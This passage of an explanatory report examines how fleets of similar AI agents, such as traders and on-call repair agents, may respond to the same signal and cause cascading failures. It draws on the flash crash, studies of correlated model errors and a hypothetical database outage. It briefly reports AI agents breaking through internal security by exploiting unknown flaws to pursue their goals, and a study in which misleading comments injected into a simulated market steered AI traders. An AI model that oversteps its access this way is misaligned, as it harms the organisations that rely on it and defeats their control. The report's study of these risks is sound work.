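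The falling price also affected the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Many had systems that paused trading after a large, sudden move to guard against heavy losses or faulty data. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes early official findings that electronic market makers had withdrawn. About 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., but the number that withdrew is unclear. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the E-mini's price had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes.

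At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute them (IFM, 2011). Buyers could therefore return without immediately having to absorb more sales. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

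The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, although we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it. An official advisory committee concluded in 2011 that the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. But it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A pause gives buyers time to return if the shortage of orders is temporary, but it can't restore a price that has fallen for a good reason.

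#### Disagreements about the cause

The mutual fund's sale is an obvious possible cause of the crash because of its size. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for 35,000 of the sales, slightly more than the gap between the two. Without it, their buying and selling might have roughly balanced, if everyone else had behaved the same way.

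Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders competed with slower ones for the last buy orders and sold their holdings as buyers became scarce. Automated traders' harmful responses to the falling price therefore included selling as well as withdrawal.

Other accounts blamed a wider range of causes or different ones. Chilton (2010), a member of the CFTC, one of the two regulators, found "no one culprit" in his statement *Crash Cart* and pointed to worrying economic news from Europe and a market already short of buyers. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, said its markets had functioned properly. Some later explanations include deliberate manipulation. These accounts disagree mainly about what started the fall and who added most to it, and several of the causes could have combined.

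The five-second pause covered only the E-mini. Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, partly because many investors had standing instructions to sell if a price dropped far enough. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels.

Regulators responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. This prevented trading from continuing on one exchange while another was paused. However, trading halts misfired in August 2015.

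## Whether AI agents respond alike

The solar inverters all switched off at 50.2 hertz because German rules required them to. An AI agent has no fixed rule for most situations, so ten agents that see the same alert could choose ten different remedies. Most of the evidence on whether they would differ comes from quizzes, games and simulated markets.

### What a fleet of AI agents can share

Suppose an AI agent instead of a watchdog script manages each of the ten checkout servers, and the shared database slows down. All ten agents might restart their servers for any of several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In the table, a runbook is a written procedure for handling a type of incident, and telemetry is the stream of measurements a system reports about itself.

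| What the agents share | Why all ten might restart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training makes a restart seem the obvious fix | Use other models for some agents |
| Prompt or runbook | The instructions recommend a restart | Rewrite the instructions |
| Tools | The agents can't do anything else | Add other tools, such as one that reports a database fault |
| Telemetry | Every agent sees slow responses and none sees the database | Add readings that help locate the fault |

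Giving half of the agents another company's model would help only if the model was the reason. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as a formula. They study AI traders, and they look at the part of a trader's behaviour that isn't simply a response to a wrong price. They divide its variance into m, which traders with the same model share, e, which all traders in the same environment share, and s, which is specific to each trader. Two traders with the same model then have a correlation of

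(m + e)/(m + e + s),

and two with different models have a correlation of e/(m + e + s).

If m is 0.3, e is 0.2 and s is 0.5, these correlations are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the same correlations applied to 100 repair agents that each restart a server 10% of the time. The standard deviation of the number of restarts would be about 21 if all the agents used one model, about 14 if every agent used a different one, and 3 if the agents were independent.

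The formula assumes that different models' habits are unrelated. Studies of their mistakes suggest that this is too optimistic.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. One leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. The other leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if errors were random.

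More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed in their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture (the model's basic design) 8. So how much accuracy matters relative to a common origin depends on which models are in the sample.

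A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A fleet of agents split between those two models would be hardly more varied than a fleet that used only one.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

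CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would, if independent, both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable.

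Several later studies found strong correlations too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among versions of Gemini, but the correlation between leading models and openly available ones was only 0.07. The experiment could not identify the cause. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that correlation rose with general capability, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. But the study had only 21 pairs of models to compare, and averaging five answers per scenario removed much of the randomness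 that a single agent would have.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' errors on 62 tasks and found a contrary result. The two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker ones averaged 0.90. The low correlation comes from one pair of models on one set of tasks, but it suggests that correlation doesn't always rise with capability.

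Flawed tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Errors in the test explained why all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer to one question and 36 did so on six others. Such errors probably account for only a small part of the overall similarity between models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at roughly 0.65 after adjustment for extreme cases. Removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

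Having several models vote doesn't necessarily correct the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

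These studies look for shared blind spots, so they set aside agreement on right answers. That agreement matters for a fleet of repair agents, because they can overfill a standby site even when each agent correctly picks it as the best place for its own service. Raw agreement, before CAPA adjusts it for accuracy, is therefore closer to what an operator needs to know.

### Whether copies can make different choices

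Agents could avoid crowding the standby site if some of them deliberately chose something else. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some instructions required only a valid answer, while others offered a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

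| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the instructions. When they were trying to differ, their written reasoning mostly discussed choosing something obscure, but copies of the same model often chose the same obscure thing. The results varied widely between models. In this case, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time.

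An agent asked to name a city has thousands of possible answers, but a repair agent may have only three sensible options, such as restarting a service, moving it or waiting. Two agents that choose among three options at random will match a third of the time. Matching rates in operations could therefore be much higher than in this experiment, even if the agents are not similar.

Some newer models are much better at choosing differently from their own copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies in single-round games. The copies could not communicate, but each was told that the other player ran the same model. A score of 0 matches a standard game-theory benchmark, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. In the game that rewarded different choices, several openly available models scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did far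 better, and both beat the benchmark in nearly all of the games.

It isn't clear how the two models managed this. The study's method section describes the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which would make it easy for them to take different roles, but according to its discussion section they had no such labels. If labels were the reason, an operator could get the same benefit by numbering its agents. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test these two models in games with four or more players. Most of the models they did test fell below the benchmark when larger groups had to avoid congestion.

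### Competition for limited capacity

The experiments closest to the standby-site problem use versions of Arthur's El Farol bar. In 43 runs by Mori and Johnson, three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many agents had made requests in the last five to ten rounds.

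With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or four would have made requests and overloaded the system in 31.25% of rounds. All of these models date from before 2026, and the GPT models date from early 2024.

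Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison between model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the experimenters added randomness. Personality had a very large effect. With three agents and one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as random choice (25.9%). Agents told to act against the crowd overloaded it in 70% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

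Much of this overload may have come from agents making too many requests, rather than from their requests rising and falling together. Three independent agents that each made a request 80% of the time would overload a one-unit system in about 90% of rounds, about as often as the optimists did. The measured correlations between the agents were small. A different prompt or a limit on requests would reduce excessive demand, but varying the agents' timing would do little.

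The scoring also encouraged requests. An agent won a point if it made a request and the system had enough capacity, or if it held back during an overload. Otherwise it lost a point. If four rational, selfish agents choose independently and none can gain by changing how often it makes requests, each makes a request about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as these selfish agents, and only the larger ones did worse. A coin toss is a fair benchmark for safety, but the agents were not told to aim for it.

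Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a group that took part in overloads in 21% of rounds on average. Every overload of a two-unit system involves at least three of the four agents. If these are the runs with overload in 72.5% of rounds, their agents must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds on average, which is too high for the group's average to be 21%.

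An earlier experiment, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), let 20 agents talk to each other and move around. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity, and the agents behaved more like sociable people than like optimisers.

#### A test with 2026 models

No exact replication with newer models has appeared, but *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) comes close. It uses the minority game, in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, using either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. Chong and colleagues analysed only the last 50 rounds, to give the agents time to adapt.

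When all eleven agents used Pro, they lost 0.40 points per round on average. With Flash-Lite they lost 0.26, about the same as players who choose by tossing a coin. The Pro agents' choices had a correlation of 0.16, and the Flash-Lite agents' choices had almost none.

By the variance formula, even a correlation of 0.16 makes the variance of the number of agents on one side 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times as large as it would be with eleven independent agents. With 100 agents and the same correlation, the variance would be almost 17 times as large as with independent agents. Nobody has yet tested whether the correlation stays the same in a fleet of that size.

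In mixed groups, a single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the ten Flash-Lite agents around it, a difference within the noise. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents. Six agents are a majority of eleven, so if all six pick the same side, they lose, whichever side it is. Each team in a company might therefore have a good reason to install the best available agent, but lose the benefit once most other teams do the same.

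This was a pilot study with one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs per condition. It supports Mori and Johnson's concern about capable models but can't show how general the problem is.

### Herding among AI traders

Results from simulated markets are more favourable. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in place of people to repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow the market. The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people did. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could still induce them to herd when herding was the best choice.

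But agents that don't herd can still respond alike. In the herding experiments, participants have their own private clues, so relying on those clues makes them act differently from one another. Repair agents that watch the same alert all have the same clue, so even if each one trusts its own reading and ignores the others, they will act together, as the ten watchdogs did.

Other market experiments have produced conflicting results about how rational AI traders are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices stayed close to the asset's true value, with fewer bubbles than in human markets. The traders' final holdings also varied less in value, which suggests that their strategies were more alike. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders expected price trends to continue and showed other human biases. It also found that prompts could change this behaviour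 considerably, so differences in prompts may explain some of the conflict.

Ross and colleagues tested how the quality of shared information affects a simulated market that mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had broadly accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the copies' share of the market grew. Their similar behaviour helped because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

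The experimenters then gave every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that in markets with only random traders. The share of trades that moved the price toward the true value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

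The comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. The experiment still resembles the false alarms in Amazon's outage. Wrong telemetry can lead a fleet that otherwise works well to do the most damage.

### What could make AI agents act differently

#### Randomness within the model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that this sampling noise was independent, with a correlation between copies' errors of −0.01 to 0.03 after accounting for the question and the run. But copies in the same run shared a prompt version, and in one model this alone raised the correlation to 0.65 when the calculation accounted only for the question.

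Independent noise weakens a shared tendency but doesn't remove it. Suppose each agent chooses the side its model favours for a given history with probability q, and the model favours each side equally often overall. Chong and colleagues show that the correlation between two agents is (2q − 1)². They estimated q at about 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives a correlation of 0.22. The correlation would be 0.04 if q were 0.6 and 0.64 if q were 0.9.

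More consistent agents would therefore be more correlated. Consistency is normally desirable in a repair agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes greater determinism in more capable models as a main theme of earlier research.

Engineers can increase randomness by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common. When Ballestero and colleagues set it as high as each model allowed, copies of a model gave matching answers less often, but people's answers still varied more. A higher temperature also affects everything else the model writes, including its diagnosis and its commands.

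#### Deliberate random choice

Asking a model to choose at random makes its copies somewhat less likely to give the same answer. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models only tried to differ.

Giving each agent its own random number had mixed results. In the minority game, it reduced the correlation between two Pro agents from 0.24 to 0.01, and among six from 0.25 to 0.09, but barely changed it among three. The agents mostly didn't use the number as a coin toss. Choosing one side whenever the number was below one half would match only 58% of the Pro agents' choices, compared with 50% by chance.

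The surrounding software can make the random choice instead. In some of Mori and Johnson's runs, the software reversed each agent's final decision 15% of the time. If agents choose both options equally often, this cuts the correlation between any two of them by about half, because each agent's correlation with the shared signal falls by 30% and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But a 15% chance of reversing the agent's decision is hard to accept when the action is deleting a disk. A random delay is much safer because it changes only the timing of an action.

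#### Different local information

Agents on different servers see different logs, which could lead them to different conclusions. The experiments offer only indirect evidence of whether this happens. When Ballestero and colleagues gave models the ages, occupations and other traits of real participants, copies matched less often. When trying to differ, however, they still matched more often than people did. In the minority game, each agent saw its own record of choices and scores, yet the Pro agents remained correlated.

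Local information does less to make agents respond differently when their situations are similar. In Ross and colleagues' market, every trader started with the same holdings and reached its cash or stock limits at about the same time. They identify this as the main remaining similarity between different models. Ten identical servers behind one load balancer would probably also produce very similar logs.

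#### Knowledge of the other agents

Fixed scripts usually can't reason about each other, but an AI agent can if someone tells it that the others exist. In the naming experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, but this lowered the matching rate among models trying to differ by only 2 percentage points.

Agents can do worse as a group when they see one another's past choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the language model Qwen2.5 7B play six kinds of game for 20 rounds. Every agent saw a summary of the group's last result, and some also saw other agents' past choices. This extra information tended to help or do no harm in games where the agents needed to agree. In the bar game, the group generally did worse as the agents saw more, though not at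 every step. The study used only one model, which is small and fairly old.

Knowing other agents' past choices is less useful than knowing their current plans. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents sharing a network's resources tended to cooperate when they could, although the result depended on the prompt and the model. Repair agents could use a shared record of which agents have claimed space at the standby site, like the constantly updated board that Mitzenmacher tested.

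### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these experiments used agents that repair live services. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a broad assessment of research on AI risks, also finds that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Laboratory results show that correlated behaviour is possible and sometimes strong, but an operator can't use them to predict how often its own agents will choose the same repair.

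Field evidence is beginning to appear in finance. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cao and colleagues that found signs of more uniform behaviour in cryptocurrency markets as traders gained access to generative AI. *AIDA* (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. During the outages, traders released less new code, but programs already in use kept trading as before.

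Those programs could continue because, unlike most AI repair agents, they didn't need a language model to make each decision. If every agent in a fleet uses the same provider, an outage there could stop all of them at once, leaving the company without automated repairs when another fault might need fixing. That would be a common-cause failure rather than a correlated response, so using more than one provider would reduce the risk even if all of their models respond alike.

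## How AI agents on call could turn one alert into an outage

How much harm a fleet of similar AI agents can do depends on what its operators let it change. As of late 2026, the operators who describe their agents in the most detail still leave repairs to people.

### What on-call agents may change

Amazon's AI coding assistant, Kiro, has an agent that investigates faults in the systems that carry users' requests to AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Its AWS account credentials are read-only, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. In one case, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence less than 14 minutes later. The engineer on duty read it and chose the next step in one sentence.

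Anthropic's reliability team, which keeps Claude running, works in a similar way. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, team engineer Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, for example, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts all sending exactly 22 images, and then to roughly 4,000 new accounts that looked like part of a fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug. But Palcuie doesn't trust Claude to find causes, and people still carry out the repairs. The team may have changed its practice since the talk.

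Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes another team that uses Claude as the first responder when automated builds and tests fail. Mistakes there mostly delay the company's own engineers.

Some commercial products also only advise. Atomicwork's *Your On-Call Now Has an AI Buddy* describes a read-only agent that groups related alerts, opens a chat room and brings in the right engineer. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several others, including AWS DevOps Agent and Devin Oncall. Devin Oncall's maker advertises that it answers pages first and calls a person when needed. The NeuBird agent that Stevens describes can also act, but only as far as each customer's approval rules allow, so it can advise at one company and act at another. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers let their agents act alone.

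Read-only agents can still share mistakes. Kiro's system adds each correction an engineer makes to every later session, so a wrong one could mislead all the agents that follow. Somarouthu acknowledges that the pipeline that captures these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

### How well they repair faults

Researchers test these agents by breaking a system on purpose and scoring the response. In the simplest tests, the agent only has to diagnose the problem. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* gives a model recorded data from an incident and tests whether it can identify the components responsible. The best score was 47% in May, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the test, and 56.2% in late November. Longer investigations didn't reliably help. One Gemini model averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored about 46%.

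Clark and colleagues had agents running on models from early 2026 repair live test systems. The best agent fixed 78.5% of problems overall, and 83.3% of those taken from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. But they point out that a program that only restarts things repeatedly until the alert clears can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems. A company that chose its agents by such a test might get agents that restart things too readily.

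*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a stricter test, in which each repair had to keep the application healthy under continued traffic and survive a restart or a return of the trigger. The best result was 64.3%, from a configuration of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also cites a test on live databases in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

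Overlapping faults are much harder. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them. The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes, and a fixed set of rules came second with 33.5. The agents used fairly cheap models and had less than two minutes per turn, so stronger agents might do better.

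With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the methods also left users with 24–50% more degraded service than if nobody had acted, but with GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced the damage.

All of these tests put one responder in charge of the system, so an operator can't use them to predict how the same agent would perform alongside 39 others that share its database.

### Forty agents and one slow database

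A hypothetical company runs forty services, each with its own AI agent. An agent can restart its service, add servers, or change which copy of a shared database the service reads from. Each service looks up 600 records a second. Caches on its servers answer 450 of these lookups, and the other 150 go to the database. The database receives 6,000 queries a second from the forty services and can answer 10,000.

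The database answers queries in order, holds up to 30,000 in its queue and rejects the rest. Servers ignore any answer that takes more than two seconds. An empty cache takes about a minute to fill if answers arrive within that limit.

At 2:00 a.m., a backup lowers the database's capacity to 7,000 queries a second for ten minutes. Every query still gets an answer, but more slowly.

| Time | What happens | Queries per second | Capacity per second |
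|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The backup starts | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 2:02 | The same latency alert fires for all forty services, and the agents investigate | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 2:05 | Twenty agents restart their services, which empties the caches | 15,000 | 7,000 |
| 2:08 | The other twenty agents double their servers, and the new servers have empty caches | 19,500 | 7,000 |
| 2:10 | The backup ends | 19,500 | 10,000 |
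| 2:12 | All forty agents switch their services to the standby copy | 19,500, all to the standby | 10,000 for each copy |
| 2:16 | All forty agents switch back | 19,500, all to the main copy | 10,000 for each copy |

The feedback loop starts at 2:05, when each restarted service begins sending the database 600 queries a second instead of 150. Within two seconds the queue is so long that every answer arrives too late to use, so the caches can't refill. The alert had reflected the backup, but now it mostly reflects the agents' own restarts. To each agent, it looks like a database fault that is getting worse and needs a stronger response.

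Adding servers at 2:08 makes the overload worse. In each of those twenty services, the new servers take half the requests, and because their caches are empty, they send every lookup to the database. Each service's queries rise from 150 to 375 a second. When the backup ends two minutes later, the original fault is gone, but demand is almost twice what the database can handle.

At 2:12 each agent correctly finds that the standby is idle. All forty move to it, so it fails in about two seconds while the main copy is idle. The agents then find the main copy healthy and move back. If half of each group had moved at 2:12, each copy would have received 9,750 queries a second, just within its capacity, and the caches would have refilled within a couple of minutes.

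Ten restarts at once would have kept the database overloaded after the backup ended, even if the other thirty agents had done nothing. Using several models would therefore help only if it kept the number of simultaneous restarts below about ten.

Storing each service's cache outside its servers would break the loop, because the cache would survive a restart and new servers could share it. Restarts and extra servers would then add no queries to the database. Twenty services would still go down briefly while they restarted, and the company would pay for servers it didn't need, but demand would stay at 6,000. The alerts would clear shortly after 2:10, before any agent tried the standby.

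#### How realistic the agents' choices are

Restarting is a common choice. In Clark and colleagues' tests, 29–40% of the changes made by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, used a command that restarts services. The agents typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair, so these were not hasty reactions. The three minutes between the alert and the restarts are also plausible, since Fu and colleagues' agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to reach their first correct action.

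Palcuie has repeatedly seen Claude make the mistake made at 2:08. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results from processing prompts, and if they lose that cache, they have to redo much of the work. On the graphs, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that traffic had risen and the service needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times, and found that adding the correction to its instructions fixed that case but not similar ones. A new engineer who reads Claude's explanation is likely to believe it.

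The agents might also struggle to recognise the loop once it had started. When Clark and colleagues tested agents on metastable failures, the agents reliably found the trigger in the application, but none identified both of the interacting causes.

### Agents that undo each other's changes

Agents with different goals can work against each other when they respond to the same alert. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines three agents that react to a slow database at 2:17 a.m. One doubles the database's capacity, another removes what looks like excess capacity to save money, and a third sends more traffic through it. The database is down by 2:19, and no agent has logged an error.

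Suppose a service receives 450 requests a second and each server can handle 100. A performance agent adds servers when they are more than 40% busy, while a cost agent removes servers when they are less than 50% busy. The performance agent raises the number of servers to twelve, the cost agent cuts it to nine, and they repeat this indefinitely. Making the agents react more slowly wouldn't end the cycle, because no number of servers satisfies both rules.

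Vaccaro points out that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's change was deliberate or a mistake. The agent should reverse a mistake, but if it reverses a deliberate change, the two agents start undoing each other's changes.

Even a single agent can undo its own work. Fu and colleagues recorded 1,638 trials in which the agent carried out every step of the correct repair, and 41% of those trials still failed. In 38 trials, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past its safe maximum. In 145 others, it moved a maintenance window from one unsafe time to another. On eleven of twelve tasks, agents that declared the job finished within two minutes of the last correct step did better than those that took five minutes or more.

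### Losing the tools that agents depend on

Agents that only investigate can still overload the systems they read from. If 40 agents each run 25 searches after the same alert, a monitoring system that completes two searches a second would need more than eight minutes to answer all 1,000. Agents with permission to act might then try to repair faults that had already cleared, and engineers' own dashboards would be slow. An agent that divides its work among helpers, as Kiro's lead investigator does with a swarm of sub-agents on cheaper models, could add many more searches.

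Agents can also flood people with reports. As faults accumulated in Tian and colleagues' tests, one agent's incident reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per turn and another's from 13.3 to 152.2, with little increase in repairs. Kiro's team has dealt with one form of this problem, duplicate tickets, by having its agents share a record of escalations, so ten agents that find the same incident file one ticket instead of ten.

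Agents also stop working if their model provider has an outage. When Claude goes down, for example, Palcuie's team has to fix it without Claude. Kiro's agent runs on the same Kiro software that customers use, so it may fail along with the service it investigates unless the team gives it a separate route.

Models from different companies can become unavailable at the same time. Kiro sends difficult questions to models from three providers, but Amazon's Bedrock service hosts the models that Kiro offers its customers. If the agent reaches all three through Bedrock, one Bedrock outage could make them all unavailable. A large cloud outage could also prompt thousands of companies' agents to call the same few models at once.

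People would then have to take over, perhaps with less practice than they have now. Palcuie worries that if AI handles the routine work, engineers will lose their skills and newer ones won't learn from easy incidents.

### One security warning, many patches

A security warning can prompt a correlated response across many organisations. AI has made such warnings more frequent. According to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in a few months, which gives administrators more patches to install and less time to prepare each one.

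Suppose 10,000 companies install a patch with a flaw that takes six hours to show. If they install it at an even rate over a week, about 360 have it when the first company finds the flaw, and the rest can wait for a corrected version. If their agents all install it within minutes, all 10,000 have it by then. But the slower rollout gives attackers up to a week to exploit the original vulnerability.

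#### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of outages in mid-November 2026 led some people to suspect something like this. Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day. A network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States and led to more than 12,000 cancellations. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems that week.

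Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, suggested a common pressure, saying that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before. A week later, officials were still blaming the push to fix vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). These statements are compatible because a rush to patch can make separate outages more common.

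The organisations' own explanations give the patching theory only limited support. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, writes that most of the outages had been attributed to patching, but the article lists more varied causes. Chase blamed an internal software bug, United cited a technology problem, and the FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced capacity, and its servers were overwhelmed as they tried to recover. Microsoft's outage sounds like a metastable failure, but within a single company.

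The week may not have been very unusual. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, received nearly 6 million from the US in seven days, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in 30 days, when five is typical. Its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

None of these accounts offers evidence of a correlated response, with several organisations acting on the same warning at once.

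### Outages in which AI played a part

There appears to be no public account of a fleet of AI agents causing an outage by all responding in the same way. The known cases involve other kinds of failure.

Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. They treat that outage as an example of faulty AI-generated code reaching a live service, but don't describe what the AI did or give Amazon's explanation. A defect in new code can do great damage, but it is a fleet effect only if many agents react to the same signal.

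The operator's own account is easier to find for a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hochstein (2026) summarises the talk in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and compares the agents to a colleague who gets work done by using unknown software flaws to break through internal security. Hochstein sees this less as a mistake than as agents pursuing their goals in a way no person would have. The incident was a security breach rather than an outage, and nothing in Hochstein's summary suggests that a shared alert triggered it.

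Vaccaro says the kind of outage he imagines is "already happening", but his three examples are failures of ordinary automation at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare in 2025. None involved AI agents responding to an alert. Cisco sells monitoring products, so Vaccaro has a commercial interest in the warning.

The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because many of the best-documented agents are still read-only and can't cause this kind of outage.

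### Whether agents should respond first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should have AI agents respond first to every alert. Engineers set alert thresholds high to avoid waking people unnecessarily, so they miss small warning signs. If an agent answers instead, an extra alert adds very little burden, and a company can investigate even a 3% rise in its slowest response times. The agent would close false alarms, fix what it could and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled.

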